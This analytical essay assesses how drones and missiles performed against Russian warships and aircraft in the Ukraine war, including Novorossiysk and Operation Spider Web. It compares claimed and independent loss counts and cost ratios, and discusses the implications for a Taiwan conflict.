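Of the ships above 1,000 tonnes that Ukraine destroyed outright, missiles sank five, sea drones three and aerial drones none. *One Tool Among Many* (Amyot-Ariya, 2026), which sorts Russian losses up to May 2026 by weapon and tonnage, found that aerial drones had destroyed nine vessels, all under 100 tonnes. Aerial drones also helped missiles get through, as when one distracted the Moskva's air defenses. Amyot-Ariya concludes that sea drones aren't ship killers either, which goes too far, since they had already sunk the Caesar Kunikov and sank the Merkury four months later.

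Missiles also began the fleet's retreat. A timeline by the naval analyst H.I. Sutton shows Russian ships largely withdrawing in July 2022 under the threat of Harpoon and Neptune missiles, before Ukraine had used sea drones on any scale. The main missile ships left Sevastopol, the fleet's base in Crimea, in the fall of 2023, after cruise missiles hit its shipyard and headquarters. Sea drones made the rest of the Black Sea dangerous too. Clare (2025), in *A Navy of Necessity*, credits them with forcing the fleet onto the defensive and reopening Ukraine's grain exports by mid-2023. Caverley and Petersen (2025), in *Tactical Fruit Flies and a Strategic Petri Dish*, write that the exports also depended on Ukraine paying to insure merchant ships and on Russia mostly refraining from attacking them at sea.

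A sea drone costs $220,000 to $280,000, hundreds of times as much as an FPV drone. Ukraine's intelligence chief said six sea drones hit the Ivanovets before it sank (Euromaidan Press, 2024). Early missions lost nearly half their drones on the way, according to Autonomy Global's *Lessons from the Black Sea*. At that rate, six hits would take about 12 drones, costing about $3 million. Later missions used up to 22 drones, which would cost about $5.5 million. Ukraine valued the Sergei Kotov at $65 million, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 5, 2024* (2024), so even a 22-drone mission would cost only about a twelfth as much as the ship.

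The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claims a cost ratio of 1 to 20 for the whole campaign. Both ratios strongly favor Ukraine, but they are far below the thousandfold advantage in popular comparisons. Neither includes the cost of the missiles that kept Russian ships at a distance.

### Russia's adaptation and the attacks on Novorossiysk

Most of the fleet's remaining ships moved to Novorossiysk, on the Russian coast, where barriers, patrols and sailors with heavy machine guns protected them. The journalist David Axe, writing for CEPA, says sea drones destroyed no Russian warships from late 2024 to late 2025. BlackSeaNews lists no successful attack with any weapon between August 9, 2024, and August 28, 2025.

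Ukraine then sent drones and missiles under and over the barriers. In December 2025 an underwater drone hit a $400 million submarine at its moorings, according to Euromaidan Press. PLITKA's *The Novorossiysk Trap*, a Ukrainian analysis of satellite images, describes four attacks on the base between March and August 2026. In March, Ukraine used missiles and up to 200 drones. The frigate Admiral Essen burned for about 18 hours and lost radars it needs to guide its air defense missiles. On August 12, jet-powered drones, Neptune missiles and sea drones hit four ships. Ukraine struck again in September and reported hitting both of the fleet's frigates and a smaller missile ship, according to The Insider's *Ukraine says it hit three Russian warships in Novorossiysk* (2026).

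By then Ukraine had reported hitting the Admiral Essen at least six times since 2022, and it was still afloat. But PLITKA found burn marks around the missile launchers of both frigates and concluded that neither could still fire Kalibrs, the cruise missiles Russia uses against Ukrainian cities.

The fleet as a whole can still fire Kalibr missiles. It had eight ships able to launch them before August 12 and at least four afterward, according to *Ukraine finally hit three Russian Kalibr ships on 12 August* (Axe, 2026). One of the remaining ships fired at Kyiv a week later. Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, estimated that the fleet had lost about a third of its missile capacity. On November 20, the fleet's submarines went to sea to fire, its first sortie in six months, while its surface ships fired from the harbor. Together they launched more than 20 missiles, a Ukrainian navy spokesman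 said in a BlackSeaNews report.

Caverley and Petersen therefore argue that the fleet can still carry out its main missions without taking risks at sea. The fleet also obstructs Ukraine's sea drones, according to an analyst cited by Euromaidan Press (2026). But it can no longer land troops near Odesa or blockade Ukraine's ports with surface ships. If a frigate seldom leaves harbor and serves as a missile battery, a land launcher with missiles of the same range could do most of the same work more cheaply.

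### Why Western warships survived in the Red Sea

The Houthis launched hundreds of drones and missiles but sank no Western warship. The choice of weapons partly explains the contrast with the Black Sea, since the Houthis relied mostly on aerial drones and missiles, and aerial drones haven't sunk a large Russian warship either. Missile defense made a bigger difference. Western ships repeatedly shot down Houthi missiles, while the Moskva failed to stop two Neptunes.

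Russian crews also fought badly. CEPA compared footage of the three sinkings in early 2024 and found that the ships seemed to sail alone and barely sped up. Their gunners fired sporadically, didn't concentrate on the nearest boat, and apparently stopped after a single hit.

Ukraine also found its targets more easily than the Houthis, who had to find moving warships with much less help. Caverley and Petersen say Ukraine had intelligence from friendly countries and a reliable Starlink connection at sea, and that its early attacks had destroyed much of Russia's ability to watch the Black Sea. Many of the Russian ships were in port, where a planner knows the target's position in advance.

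The fighting in the Red Sea therefore doesn't show how a Western destroyer would do against 22 sea drones at night. The attack on the Merkury, a corvette that entered service in 2023 and was lying at a pier in Benghazi, gives a rough idea of the numbers involved. The defenders destroyed at least four sea drones, but two hit the ship, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026).

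If each ship can stop four boats, the Merkury and one escort could have stopped all six. Against 22 boats, two ships would stop only eight, and stopping them all would take six ships. Escorts work well against small attacks, but only a large group of ships, or a group with helicopters and jets overhead, could handle the largest missions Ukraine has launched.

### The June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases

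In Operation Spider Web, Ukraine launched 117 FPV drones from trucks parked near four Russian air bases. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* says they destroyed 41 aircraft worth more than $7 billion. Independent counts are much lower:

| Source | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 destroyed |
| CyberBoroshno, from video | 22 damaged |
| Tochnyi, from satellite images and video | 12 destroyed, 3 heavily damaged, 10 attacked with unknown results |
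| Arms Control Association | 12 destroyed |
| American officials | About 10 destroyed |

The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects several of these counts, including CyberBoroshno's. Tochnyi's *Delving into “Operation Spider’s Web”* and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* both list the 12 destroyed aircraft as seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. Radar images published by Janes confirm five of them. A satellite count could miss damage that didn't start a fire, so 12 is probably a minimum, but no public evidence supports a count of 41.

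Not every aircraft was equally valuable. Some of the Tu-22M3s that the drones attacked were missing parts and had a layer of moss, and one of the A-50 radar planes hadn't moved in years. But the Tu-95s at the Olenya base seemed to be in service, and one had a cruise missile under its wing.

The drones needed both pilots and software. President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator, working from Ukraine. The security service said some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence. Tochnyi saw delayed corrections and overcorrections in the videos, which suggests that people were flying the drones on delayed video. Only 41 clips are public, so nobody outside Ukraine knows how the other 76 drones flew or how many of them arrived. The 117 drones destroyed twelve aircraft, or about one for every ten drones launched.

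### The full cost of the raid

Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack*, compares $35,000 worth of drones with $7 billion worth of aircraft and asks why anyone would build more such planes. The ratio is about 1 to 200,000, but it omits the cost of more than a year and a half of secret preparation inside Russia and relies on Ukraine's count.

Ukraine hasn't published the full cost of the raid. If 100 people worked on it for 18 months at $50,000 a year each, labor would have cost $7.5 million. Suppose trucks, drones and everything else brought the total to $10 million. Ukraine's own valuation works out to about $170 million per aircraft, or about $2 billion for 12, so the ratio of the raid's cost to the aircraft's value would be about 1 to 200. If the raid cost ten times as much, the ratio would still be about 1 to 20.

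On any reasonable assumptions, the raid cost much less than the damage it did, even though the headline ratio was probably about a thousand times too favorable. The dollar value may also understate the loss, because Russia can't buy new Tu-95s. But the method depended on surprise. Russia now knows to look for trucks near its bases, so a second raid of this kind would probably cost more and achieve less.

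### Aircraft in flight, helicopters and radars

A Tu-95 cruises at about 700 kilometers an hour, much faster than an FPV drone, and launches its missiles hundreds of kilometers from their targets, so the raid doesn't show that cheap drones threaten bombers in the air.

Parked aircraft were vulnerable before drones were common. In October 2023 Ukraine fired six ATACMS ballistic missiles at airfields in Berdiansk and Luhansk. Satellite images showed eight helicopters destroyed and five damaged beyond repair. The six missiles put about as many aircraft out of action as 117 drones did in 2025, though helicopters are cheaper than bombers. The drones' advantage was that they could strike the Belaya base in Siberia, which is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine and far beyond the range of ATACMS.

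Helicopters are more exposed in flight because they are slow and fly low. Russia used them to hunt sea drones until Ukraine armed some of the boats with heat-seeking missiles. By January 2025 these missiles had shot down two Mi-8 helicopters and damaged a third, according to The Maritime Executive. Axe says sea drones have since shot down jets too. In such attacks, the weapon is still a conventional missile, which a cheap boat carries within range.

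There are no good totals for helicopters and radars. PLITKA reports a hit on one S-300 radar in the August attack on Novorossiysk. The Institute for the Study of War counted 107 strikes on Russian air defenses and radars, but crews can repair some of the radars, so the count doesn't show how many Russia lost permanently.

### What armed forces have bought and protected

The countries with the most experience of drones have so far mostly added them to their existing forces rather than giving up large platforms, which suggests that these platforms are not obsolete. Ukraine has rewritten its naval doctrine around uncrewed systems, yet Axe reports that it is investing billions of dollars in new anti-ship cruise missiles. These may cost five or six times as much as a sea drone, but they are faster, harder to stop and more destructive. Ukraine's air force still depends on F-16s to catch Russia's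 jet-powered drones.

The United States used explosive sea drones in combat for the first time on July 12, 2026, when three of them blew up a dry dock holding a submarine at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Axe thinks the attack is better evidence of the state of Iran's coastal defenses after months of bombing than of what the boats can do. Most American attacks on ships in that war used missiles launched from aircraft.

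Russia has hidden its ships from Ukraine's sea drones and has also begun to copy the drones. The British defense ministry judged in January 2026 that the Russian navy was trying to develop its own sea drones and better defenses against Ukraine's, according to The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea*. In October, BlackSeaNews carried a report that Russia considered the nuclear-powered cruiser Pyotr Veliky not worth repairing. This is weak evidence about drones, since the cruiser is decades old and belongs to the Northern Fleet.

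Shelters are the obvious protection for aircraft. A $5 million shelter for a $170 million bomber would pay for itself if it cut the chance of losing the bomber by three percentage points. A thick roof should stop an FPV drone's small charge, forcing the attacker to use a much larger and more expensive weapon. But a shelter for a Tu-95, which has a 50-meter wingspan, would cost more, and a drone could still wait nearby for the doors to open.

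Protecting aircraft can also delay flights. Russian crews had covered some bombers with old tires, but Tochnyi found fewer tires, or none, on the aircraft that looked ready to fly. Crews may have left them off because removing dozens of tires before each flight takes time.

The case for giving up large warships and aircraft is stronger where something cheaper can do the same job. Ukraine had no fleet of its own but closed the western Black Sea to Russian warships, so a country that only needs to keep an enemy away from its coast may not need frigates. But sea drones can't carry an army across a sea or protect a convoy from air attack for a week. Drones would also struggle to replace a bomber that carries several large cruise missiles thousands of kilometers, unless they became nearly as big and expensive as the missiles.

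### How much carries over to a war over Taiwan

For a defender, the most important similarity between the Taiwan Strait and the Black Sea is that an invasion fleet would have to come within reach of the coast. The strait is about 180 kilometers wide, so a sea drone traveling at 70 kilometers an hour could cross it in about two and a half hours. Caverley and Petersen, who are otherwise skeptical, accept that drones could make defense dominant in such confined waters. An American commander has proposed turning the strait into a "hellscape" of drones, and Axe says Taiwan is practically rewriting its plans around a large flotilla of sea drones.

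Other conditions would be less favorable for Taiwan than they were for Ukraine, which had calm water and a mostly reliable satellite link. Russia couldn't easily replace its ships and was slow to develop tactics against drone boats. China could send far more ships, has had years to study Ukraine's methods, and could attack Taiwan's launch sites before its fleet sailed. Cogan and Panda expect drones to increase an invader's losses and make its forces harder to supply, but they also expect each side to adapt faster, so an early advantage might not last.

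Distance is a bigger problem for American forces. A sea drone would take about 14 hours to reach a Chinese ship 1,000 kilometers away. In that time, a ship sailing at 50 kilometers an hour could move 700 kilometers in any direction, putting it anywhere in an area of about 1.5 million square kilometers. The drone would need reliable updates on the ship's position throughout the trip, despite enemy jamming. Distance gives American carriers the same protection from Chinese sea drones.

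Caverley and Petersen add that longer trips in rougher water need bigger and more expensive boats, and that there is no crew on board to fix a breakdown. They expect more capable sea drones to resemble either ships or missiles. Ukraine has since attacked far beyond the Black Sea, but a mother ship carried the drones that sank the Merkury to their launch area, according to UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea*, and the target was tied up in port.

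A middle course is to build uncrewed ships large enough to carry missiles. International Policy Digest argues that these ships wouldn't win a war over Taiwan by themselves but could help destroy an invasion fleet sooner. Even a slightly shorter war, it argues, could save dozens of aircraft and several crewed warships. The argument depends on the ships still being cheap enough to lose once the navy has added the missiles, sensors and engines they need in the Pacific.

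FPV drones hidden in a truck could be effective against American aircraft parked in the open at air bases, at least on the first day. But bases in Taiwan and Okinawa are also within range of many Chinese missiles, which can crater runways and break through shelters that would stop a small drone. Caverley and Petersen consider missiles the main danger to American bases and ports. They think the US Navy has more to learn from Russia's fleet than from Ukraine's drone crews, because it would be the side operating far from home, from a few bases that the enemy can hit.
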